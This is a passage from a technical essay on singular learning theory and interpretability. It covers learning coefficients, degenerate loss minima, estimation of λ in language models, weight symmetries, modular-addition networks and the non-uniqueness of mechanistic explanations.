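When m = 1, halving a small ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify the low-loss region. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. So λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) on the hyperbola xy = 1, although the second minimum is about fifty times as sharp.

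### Bayesian model evidence

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior density φ(w) over the weights. The evidence for a model is the probability of the n training examples, averaged over this prior. If L_n(w) is the average negative log-likelihood per example, the evidence is

Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

Sumio Watanabe developed the theory of this integral for models with degenerate minima. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, gives the main formula as

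−log Z_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms,

where w₀ is a best parameter. The first term measures fit and the second complexity.

We can derive the λ log n term by replacing L_n with its expected value L and grouping the weights by their excess loss ε. The integral then becomes exp(−nL(w₀)) times ∫ e^(−nε) dV(ε). If V(ε) = cε^λ, the second factor equals a constant times n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm contains λ log n. In effect, this factor measures the volume of the weights whose excess loss is at most about 1/n.

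At an isolated nondegenerate minimum, k equals the number of parameters d, so the complexity term is (d/2) log n. The Bayesian information criterion uses this term for every model, so when the minima form a Morse-Bott manifold, it overstates the complexity by ½ log n for each flat direction. For example, the query and key weights of one attention head of size 64, without rotary embeddings, have 4,096 symmetry directions, so estimating λ as d/2 overstates it by at least 2,048.

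The relevant minima are those of the expected loss L, which may form a smaller set than the weights that fit one training set. In the network with two squared hidden units, the minima form the torus if only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) ever occur, and then λ = 1. If the inputs vary in all directions, the data also determine the angle between the rows of weights (for rows that are not parallel). Only the common rotation remains free, and λ rises to 3/2. Counting all four weights would give λ = 2 in both cases.

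### Where probability settles at low temperature

Now draw the weights at random with density proportional to φ(w) exp(−βL(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. As β grows, the probability concentrates on S. Integrating over the normal directions at p gives

(2π/β)^(k/2) φ(p) det(H_N(p))^(−1/2).

The power of β is the same everywhere on S, so in the limit the probability per unit of area is proportional to φ(p) det(H_N(p))^(−1/2). The distribution puts more probability on parts of S around which the loss is flatter, but it does not concentrate at the flattest point.

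On the branch of xy = 1 with x > 0, the normal curvature is x² + y² and an element of arc length is √(x² + y²) dx/x. Multiplying the arc length by the curvature to the power −½ leaves

dx/x,

which is uniform in log x. The stretch from x = 1 to x = 10 therefore has the same weight as the stretch from 10 to 100. The total is infinite, so without a prior there is no limiting probability distribution. A Gaussian prior exp(−½γ(x² + y²)) makes the total finite. With γ = 0.01, the density in log x is nearly flat around x = 1 and falls to about 37 percent of its peak at x ≈ 14 and x ≈ 1/14.

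Label noise, by contrast, moves the weights towards (1, 1). Noise that is equal in every direction causes a weaker drift towards low curvature, which balances the random walk along the valley when the weights are distributed according to the measure dx/x.

The torus with correlated inputs shows that a steep stretch of minima need not have less probability overall. The curvatures of the loss vary with the angle φ between the two blocks, but a linear change of variables makes them constant and multiplies all volumes by the same factor. So if the prior is uniform near the torus, φ is uniformly distributed, whatever the correlation.

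### Degenerate minima take up more room

The minima of y⁴ form a smooth line of codimension 1, as do those of y². But y⁴ is at most ε when |y| ≤ ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼ instead of ½. For x²y² on the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1, the area is

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the points near the crossing, where the valley walls flatten out.

| Function | λ | m | Łojasiewicz exponent | Share of the square below 10⁻⁴ | Share below 10⁻⁸ |
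|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1% | 0.01% |
| x²y² | ½ | 2 | ¾ | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| y⁴ | ¼ | 1 | ¾ | 10% | 1% |

λ distinguishes y⁴ from x²y², which have the same Łojasiewicz exponent, but it does not distinguish x²y² from y². The exponent describes how slowly a function steepens in the worst direction, whereas λ describes how much space has low values.

Kurumadani states the general rule for computing λ in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). Resolution of singularities turns the excess loss into a monomial with exponents kᵢ, up to a nonzero factor, and multiplies volumes by another monomial with exponents hᵢ. Then λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ, and m is the number of variables that attain it at the same point. For the cusp (y² − x³)², substituting x = u² and y = u³v for x > 0 gives u¹²(v² − 1)², with volume factor 2u⁴.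 The variable u gives 5/12, which is less than the ½ from the smooth parts of the curve, so λ = 5/12 at the cusp.

In a network with many idle units, λ can be far below half the codimension. For example, a network with 100 hyperbolic-tangent units, one input, no biases, and output Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx) has 200 weights. If the target is zero, the minima have codimension 100, so λ would be 50 if the loss were Morse-Bott. At the point where all the weights are zero, Kurumadani's upper bound on λ is 5, which agrees with the exact value already known for one input.

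Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem in which the budget is the number of spare input weights, here 100. The items are the terms in the output's Taylor series, each priced at its order (1, 3, 5 and so on), and 2λ is the number of items the budget covers. Since 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, 2λ is 10. A volume estimate gives the same answer. Input weights of size at most t occupy a fraction of about t¹⁰⁰ of the available volume, and keeping the term of order s below √ε restricts the output weights to a fraction of about √ε/tˢ. For the first ten terms, the output-weight fractions multiply to about ε⁵/t¹⁰⁰. Multiplying by the input-weight fraction cancels t¹⁰⁰ and leaves ε⁵, up to a logarithmic factor.

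### The toy model of superposition

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network small enough for exact calculation. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The version here compresses six numbers into two and then tries to recover them. For an input x it computes

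ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative entries by zero, W has two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases. That makes 18 parameters. Each input has one entry in a random position, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and zeros elsewhere. The columns of W are six arrows in the plane, one for each feature.

Chen and colleagues found critical points at which the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon:

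| Arrangement | Flat directions | Normal directions | λ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sided, sixth output always zero | 4 | 14 | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Five-sided, sixth output constant | 1 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Six-sided | 1 | 17 | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The six-sided solution has one flat direction, which rotates all the arrows together without changing the output. In the first five-sided solution, the sixth output has a negative bias and never switches on. Its bias can vary freely, and so can both coordinates of its arrow, as long as the arrow stays short. The six-sided solution fixes these three numbers, and each adds ½ to λ, so λ rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5.

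The second five-sided solution always returns the sixth feature's average value, 1/12, for that feature. This fixes the feature's bias and requires its arrow to have length zero. The solution is therefore as complex as the hexagon by this measure, even though its loss is higher.

Watanabe's formula predicts when a Bayesian should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon. The hexagon saves 0.02055 in loss per example but costs 1.5 log n in complexity, plus 2.75 because the prior disfavours its larger weights. The two sides balance at n ≈ 601. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior distribution, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Without the prior's contribution, the prediction would have been about 445, so the bounded terms matter at this size. (The calculation uses the full squared error as the negative log-likelihood. The noise model in the paper would halve it, which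 would move the prediction to about 1,300.)

Stochastic gradient descent does not have to follow the posterior. Chen and colleagues saw training pass through a series of plateaus, each with lower loss and higher estimated λ than the last, but never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

### When the rank determines λ

Counting normal directions worked for these polygons because the loss is Morse-Bott there. A theorem by Graziani gives conditions under which the same count holds for networks whose activation is a power. The conditions concern the Jacobian of the map from the weights to the function they compute. If this Jacobian has the largest possible rank k at every allowed parameter that produces the target, and at least one such parameter lies in the interior of the allowed region, then λ = k/2 and m = 1. Near each of these parameters, the loss in suitable coordinates lies between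 two positive multiples of x₁² + … + x_k².

The theorem covers some targets at which the set of functions the network can compute is singular. For example, λ does not change if two sheets of that set cross at the target, because the volume near any one parameter depends only on the sheet it maps to.

A drop in rank does lower λ. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the symmetry group. Graziani proves that if the rank is r < d at an interior parameter with no inactive or redundant neurons, then

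λ ≤ (d + r)/4,

which is less than d/2. The reduced energy of Amdeberhan and Hà explains the bound. The r steep directions contribute r/2. In the remaining d − r directions the loss begins at fourth order or higher, so each contributes at most ¼.

Idle neurons can lower λ further. In Graziani's example, a network with two weights, a and b, computes b·aʳxʳ, where r is now the power in the activation. λ is ½ when the target is nonzero and 1/(2r) when the target is zero, which gives ¼ for a quadratic activation.

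### Estimating λ by sampling

For most large networks, nobody knows how to calculate λ exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it at trained weights w* by sampling nearby weights with density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²),

where the second term keeps the samples near w*. Their estimate is

nβ (average of L_n over the samples − L_n(w*)).

This works in principle because, when the volume scales as ε^λ, the excess loss ε has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε), whose mean is λ/(nβ). In a quadratic valley, each normal direction adds ½ to λ and each flat direction adds nothing. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics draws the samples by taking minibatch gradient steps with an added pull towards w* and Gaussian noise.

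When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applied a variant of the coefficient to single attention heads in a two-layer language model to track how the heads came to differ during training.

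Estimates of λ can be checked directly on deep linear networks, because theorems give the exact value. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. All five had almost no average error at some step size, but many runs of plain Langevin sampling diverged at those step sizes. Two versions that adapt the step to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

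The errors also depended on the kind of minimum. Plain Langevin sampling was accurate at typical minima but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated λ at typical minima. A change in an estimate can therefore come partly from a change in the sampler's error.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for the Pythia language models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 processor. The estimated values were in the hundreds, which the researchers describe as unrealistic for models of this size.

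Their settings suggest two reasons. They used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. In a quadratic valley, the pull towards w* reduces the contribution of a direction with curvature h from ½ to

½ h/(h + γ/(nβ)) = ½ h/(h + 10).

A direction with curvature 1 then adds about 0.05 to the estimate, and the estimate misses most directions of low curvature. The samples are also far from the limit of small excess loss that defines λ. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the average loss of the sampled weights is 3.3 nats per token higher than the trained model's.

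The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log n, but Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report that other values are more convenient because the sampler behaves better. The choice of β changes the estimate in practice, although in principle it should not, and Urdshals and colleagues compare only checkpoints of the same model with the same settings.

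Within those limits, the estimated λ does track how coarsely a network's weights can be rounded. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of levels needed was nearly linear in the estimated λ, with R² of at least 0.98. This is weaker support than it looks, because both quantities generally rise during training and the fits leave out some checkpoints. It also doesn't validate the size of the estimates. Their theory predicts (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, which for λ = 500 and d = 6.9 billion weights is less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

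### Can λ identify a Morse-Bott minimum?

Even an exact value of λ doesn't show that a minimum is Morse-Bott. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in deep linear networks λ always equals half the local codimension, including where branches of the solution set meet. For two 2 × 2 layers whose product should be zero, the largest branch has codimension 3. At the origin λ is 3/2 and m is 1, just as at a Morse-Bott minimum of codimension 3, but the Hessian there is zero instead of having rank 3.

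At a minimum of an analytic loss, the learning coefficient λ is r/2, where r is the rank of the Hessian, plus the contribution of the reduced energy. That contribution is zero if the reduced energy vanishes identically and positive otherwise, so by the theorem of Amdeberhan and Hà, the loss is Morse-Bott at the minimum exactly when λ = r/2. At the origin of the two-layer network, r/2 is 0 and λ is 3/2, so the loss is not Morse-Bott there.

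Current estimates are too crude for this test in a large network. A single quartic direction changes the difference λ − r/2 by only ¼, and a small Hessian eigenvalue is hard to distinguish numerically from zero. For the Pythia models, even the order of magnitude of λ is uncertain.

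## What a continuum of solutions means for interpreting trained weights

A trained network's weights are one point on a manifold of minima, and a different random initialization would probably have led to another. How much this matters depends on what changes along the manifold. Some movements preserve the network's output on every possible input, so position along them carries no information about what the network computes. Others preserve the output only on the training inputs and change how the network behaves on new data.

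### A test with two Jacobians

Both kinds of movement leave the training outputs unchanged, so both directions lie in the kernel of the Jacobian D on the training inputs. Adding rows to D for inputs outside the training set can distinguish them, because a direction that is flat only on the training data can then drop out of the kernel. Any direction that remains preserves the outputs on the added inputs too, at least to first order.

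The network with two squared hidden units has a weight matrix U with rows u₁ and u₂. Its output on the input a is |a₁u₁ + a₂u₂|², and the gradient of the output with respect to uᵢ is 2aᵢ(a₁u₁ + a₂u₂). The training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and 4, fix only the lengths of the rows. At the minimum with u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (1, √3), the angle φ between the rows is 60 degrees. Rotating both rows together from there moves the weights in the direction (0, 1, −√3, 1), and rotating only the second row moves them in the direction (0, 0, −√3, 1).

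| Input | Gradient of the output | Change when both rows turn | Change when only the second turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), training | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), training | (0, 0, 2, 2√3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), new | (4, 2√3, 4, 2√3) | 0 | −2√3 |

The kernel has dimension 2 on the training inputs and dimension 1 after adding (1, 1). Adding more inputs cannot reduce the dimension further, because rotating both rows together is an exact symmetry. Rotating only the second row by one degree changes the output on (1, 1) from 7 to about 6.94.

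The test uses only first derivatives, so it can fail at special points. When the rows are parallel, the kernel has dimension 2 on both sets of inputs, yet turning one row by a small angle φ lowers the output on (1, 1) from 9 to about 9 − 2φ². Repeating the test at a nearby minimum reveals the difference. The result also depends on the choice of extra inputs, since a direction that passes the test on a thousand of them may fail on the next. In a large network, there is no need to store D, because computing Dv for one direction v takes about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network.

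This test does not use labels, so it also works where the training loss is positive. There, two networks can have equal loss because they make different mistakes of the same total size. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* with a "behavioural loss", the mean squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original. The original weights are a global minimum of this loss even if training stopped early, and its Hessian there is proportional to DᵀD. They compute this loss on the training data, and computing it on wider data gives the test above.

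Measuring the learning coefficient of the behavioural loss at a chosen tolerance ε, instead of in the limit ε → 0, ignores differences too small to matter. For example, if the behavioural loss along a direction w is c²w² + w⁴, the direction counts as quartic when ε is well above c⁴ and as quadratic when ε is well below it.

### What one can read from the weights

A quantity is safe to interpret if it stays constant under every weight change that preserves the function. For two linear maps in succession, these quantities are the product UVᵀ and anything computed from it, such as its rank and singular values. For an attention head, they are the query–key product W_QᵀW_K and the corresponding product of the value and output matrices. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that any measurement based on one of these matrices alone describes the coordinates and not the head. For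 example, multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 makes the norm of the query matrix ten times larger but leaves every attention score the same. Ranking heads by the size of their query weights is therefore meaningless without further conventions.

*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) starts from W_QᵀW_K for this reason. With rotary position embeddings one can read more than this product. If W_Q,j and W_K,j are the parts of the weights that belong to the j-th plane, and J is a quarter turn in that plane, the score at relative position τ is

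Σⱼ xᵀ[cos(τθⱼ) W_Q,jᵀW_K,j + sin(τθⱼ) W_Q,jᵀJW_K,j]x′.

Both matrices in the bracket are invariant for each plane separately, and together they determine how the head's score depends on distance. W_QᵀW_K is the sum of the first matrix over all planes, so it gives the score only at distance zero.

Where weight decay has reduced the freedom to rotations, the rows' lengths and the angles between them can also be read from the weights. In the squared-unit network, the rows have lengths 1 and 2 and an angle of 60 degrees under any rotation, and UUᵀ always has eigenvalues of about 4.30 and 0.70. The individual entries change. Before any rotation, the second hidden unit has weight zero on the first input coordinate. After a rotation by 30 degrees, the rows are (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 2), and the first hidden unit has weight zero on the second input coordinate. Describing the units one by one would therefore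 give two different accounts of the same function.

One way to handle this ambiguity is to agree on a standard representative of each set of equivalent solutions. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) takes the singular value decomposition W_OW_V = AΣBᵀ and sets W_O = AΣ^(1/2) and W_V = Σ^(1/2)Bᵀ. If the nonzero singular values are all different, this fixes every coordinate up to sign. Analyses that use this convention can be compared, but the axes aren't necessarily meaningful, since a concept the network uses need not lie along a singular vector.

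### What ties the weights to their coordinates

Elementwise activations remove most of the rotational freedom. A rectified linear unit acts on one number at a time, so mixing two units usually changes the function. In general, only reordering and rescaling the units leave it unchanged. Weight decay fixes the scale, so one can interpret a single unit's weights even though the order of the units is arbitrary. The squared-unit network keeps its rotational freedom because it adds its squared units with equal weights.

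Adaptive optimisers break the symmetry in a weaker sense. Adam can bias training towards weights that line up with the axes, as it does with label noise on the torus of minima, but rotating the network along the orbit still changes neither its loss nor its function. Any alignment Adam causes is therefore evidence about the optimiser.

Regularities that appear across many networks can also come from training rather than from the task. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies when two deep linear networks are aligned, meaning that they represent inputs with the same inner products between hidden vectors. Changing the hidden coordinates by an invertible matrix alters these inner products unless the matrix is orthogonal, so almost all global minima are unaligned. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent nevertheless finds aligned ones.

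### Free phases in modular addition

Modular addition is the best-studied case. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to return the remainder of a + b on division by p, just as ten o'clock plus three hours makes one o'clock. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve it with one hidden layer of squared units. Each unit has a frequency k. With ω = 2πk/p, its weights for the inputs a and b and for a possible answer c are

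cos(ωa + φ₁), cos(ωb + φ₂) and cos(ωc + φ₃).

Squaring the sum of the first two and multiplying by the third produces the term

½ cos(ω(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃),

among others. If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, this term is largest at the right answer in every unit. The remaining terms still contain φ₁ and φ₂, and they cancel when enough units with different phases contribute. With N units of one frequency and random phases, the useful terms add up to a multiple of N and the others to something like √N, so a hundred units leave errors on the order of 10 percent. Gromov found that trained networks do better than this, because their phases are not independent.

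So each unit has two phases that look free. Whether they really are depends on the other units, and a simpler version of the network shows how. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, gave both inputs the same weights, so that φ₁ = φ₂ = φ, and after training the output phase was 2φ. With squared units, one unit's contribution to the score of answer c is then proportional to

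cos²(ω(a − b)/2) [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

If the units of one frequency have equal magnitudes, their phases affect the output only through the two sums Σ e^(2iφ) and Σ e^(4iφ). Changing the phases while keeping both sums constant therefore leaves the output unchanged on all p² possible input pairs.

The N phases range over an N-dimensional torus, but the solutions He and colleagues analyse occupy only the part where both sums are zero. Two complex sums impose four real conditions, so for N of at least 5 the solutions generally have dimension N − 4. With three units, the doubled phases 2φ must lie 120 degrees apart and can only rotate together. With six units, they form two such triangles that can rotate independently, so the solutions form two-dimensional tori. Different tori cross where the two triangles coincide, because the triangles can then exchange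 units. As in other networks, the crossings occur where neurons are duplicated, in this case up to sign.

Gromov's network, which has separate phases for a and b, has seven sums to cancel instead of two. Nine units per frequency are enough if they cover every combination of three evenly spaced values of φ₁ and three of φ₂. *Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024) gives a systematic way to build such solutions. Placing the hidden units of two networks side by side adds their corresponding sums, and a suitable product of the two networks multiplies them, so a sum that vanishes in one factor also vanishes in the product.

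With rectified units, the expansion has infinitely many terms, and the freedom is only approximate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network whose units have random input phases, and an output phase equal to their sum, still gives the right answer with probability approaching one as the width grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that trained networks have evenly spread, independent input phases, including when they add pairs of remainders modulo 3 and 5. In all these networks, one can read a unit's frequency and the relation φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ from the weights, but a single phase has no meaning without the others.

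Training on only some of the pairs adds flatness of the other kind. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 rectified networks of width 512 on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8 percent, while accuracy on the other pairs rose from zero to above 90 percent. The training loss alone would have given little indication of this change. The networks weren't moving along an exact minimum manifold, however, since the loss was positive and not quite constant.

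### Clocks, pizzas and discs

The learned algorithm itself has had several descriptions. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, distinguished two. In the "Clock", which Nanda and colleagues had described before, the network places a and b on a circle and adds their angles. In the "Pizza", it averages the two points on the circle and determines which slice of the disc the average falls in. Each frequency then gives answer c one of these scores:

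Clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| cos(ω(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes a pizza network less able to distinguish the correct answer for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, and the network compensates by using several frequencies. In a transformer with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores for a single frequency, while the clock formula explained about 75 percent. A transformer with trained attention looked more like a clock network.

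Networks on the same symmetry orbit produce identical outputs. A clock network and a pizza network can both answer every question correctly, but they give the possible answers different scores, so they can't lie on the same orbit.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They collected the inputs to all first-layer units that share a frequency and plotted one point for each pair (a, b). If φ₁ = φ₂ in every unit, the points fill a disc. If the two phases are independent, the points lie on a torus. This torus describes activations inside one network and is distinct from a torus of solutions in weight space. Across hundreds of trained networks, constant and trained attention both gave discs, and so did the clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only networks that received the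 two embeddings side by side gave a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

The disc in the published clock model is strong evidence against the original account of how that model works, but the measured difference between the two models remains. Zhong and colleagues rated how little the right answer's score depends on a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.17 for one model and 0.85 for the other. Whether to call that one algorithm or two depends partly on how coarse a description one wants.

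Earlier work had reported that networks use all frequencies for modular multiplication but only a few for modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this difference to the basis used to measure the frequencies, which depends on the order in which the researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and multiplying numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so their product is 3⁵ = 5. When the numbers are listed by exponent, the weights learned for multiplication also have only a few frequencies.

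### Aligning two networks before comparing them

Comparing weights directly can make functionally identical networks look unrelated. The squared-unit network and a copy with both rows turned by 90 degrees compute the same function, but averaging their weights multiplies the length of every row by √½, so the averaged network returns half the correct output on every input.

When solutions can differ by a rotation or reflection, the best alignment has a closed form. If U′ᵀU = AΣBᵀ is a singular value decomposition, then U′ABᵀ is as close to U as any rotation or reflection of U′ can be. Any remaining difference is a difference in function. For example, if the angle between two rows is 60 degrees in one solution and 120 degrees in the other, no rotation or reflection can make the solutions match.

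Units with elementwise activations need to be matched one by one instead. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) recounts a conjecture that reordering hidden units is enough to join any two trained solutions by a straight line of low loss. Transformers need more than reordering. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes each head by its query–key and value–output products, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates inside the head, and then matches heads between networks. The matching need not be one to one, because a head can be split into two that keep its query–key product and divide its value–output product into shares α and 1 − α. The outputs of the two heads add up to the output of the original.

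Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare two networks without specifying the algorithm either one uses. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. Then they use a similarity measure based on linear maps to check whether a network's hidden representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. On six hand-built transformers that detect permutations of ten numbers, the average score was 0.43 among the four that sort and 0.01 between those and the two that count. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, language models scored 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

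### Using degeneracy to choose a basis

Bushnaq and colleagues propose using the free directions to help interpret networks. Suppose a layer has 100 units, but its activations on the data span only 80 dimensions. The incoming weights of each unit in the next layer can then change in 20 independent directions without affecting the output on any example. Linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer creates similar freedom, and so do rectified units that switch on for exactly the same examples, since they act as a linear map on those examples. The "Interaction Basis" is a set of coordinates that does not depend on where training ends up along the free directions that come from activations and gradients. They argue that features should interact more sparsely in such coordinates, and give some evidence.

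This freedom holds only on the particular data set that the new basis describes. An unusual input may produce activations outside the 80 dimensions, and the weights that the basis leaves out then affect the output.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) centers on how degeneracy depends on the data. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components so that each input needs as few of them as possible. One can remove a component on the inputs that do not need it, so its direction is degenerate on that subset of the data, which the method finds without having it specified in advance.

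Another approach is to build the symmetry in before training. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) did this for small transformers that learn to classify points from examples in their input. The weight matrices became regular enough to summarise with two numbers per block, and the simple update rule read off from them matched the outputs of an ordinary transformer with an R² of about 0.9. This is good evidence that the ordinary model's irregular weights implemented much the same rule, though the rule leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained.

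### Does a network have one explanation?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation identify only one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then enumerated its subnetworks, or circuits, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each allowed an average of 536 different readings of its neurons as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm would. They found 159, including matches for both algorithms. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced that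 number.

For trained weights, it is largely true that most ambiguity comes from arbitrary coordinates and that invariant descriptions remove it. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) credits Wang and Wang with a complete characterisation of the symmetries relating these coordinates in standard transformers, including those with rotary position embeddings.

But the XOR result concerns one network with fixed weights. Its many explanations all describe the same point in weight space, so no choice of invariants on a minimum manifold can merge them. They arise when we go from the computation to a description of it. Some reflect lenient criteria, since a circuit that works on its own may use a route that the full network does not depend on. But the 159 matches passed a stricter test that compares the effects of interventions, and that is still far too many to single out one explanation.

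*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that the intervention test becomes vacuous if we may use any function, however complicated, to translate between activations and an algorithm's variables. Such translations scored over 80 percent even on networks with random weights. A less arbitrary rule, based on symmetry, would allow only translations that correspond to changes that preserve what the network computes, such as invertible linear maps for queries and keys but only reordering and rescaling for rectified units. This would exclude the worst cases, but it would not have helped with XOR, where the readings used only thresholds on single neurons.

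The problem may be milder in larger models, but it doesn't vanish. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured uniqueness in real models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers state the assumptions that make an explanation unique. For example, a well-known analysis of GPT-2 left unstated the assumption that a circuit contains every causal pathway.

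Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people change it. On that view, two explanations that disagree about some new input or intervention need to be tested by experiment. If they agree on every input and intervention, the choice has to rest on something else, such as simplicity, but in the XOR network simplicity did not single out one explanation.
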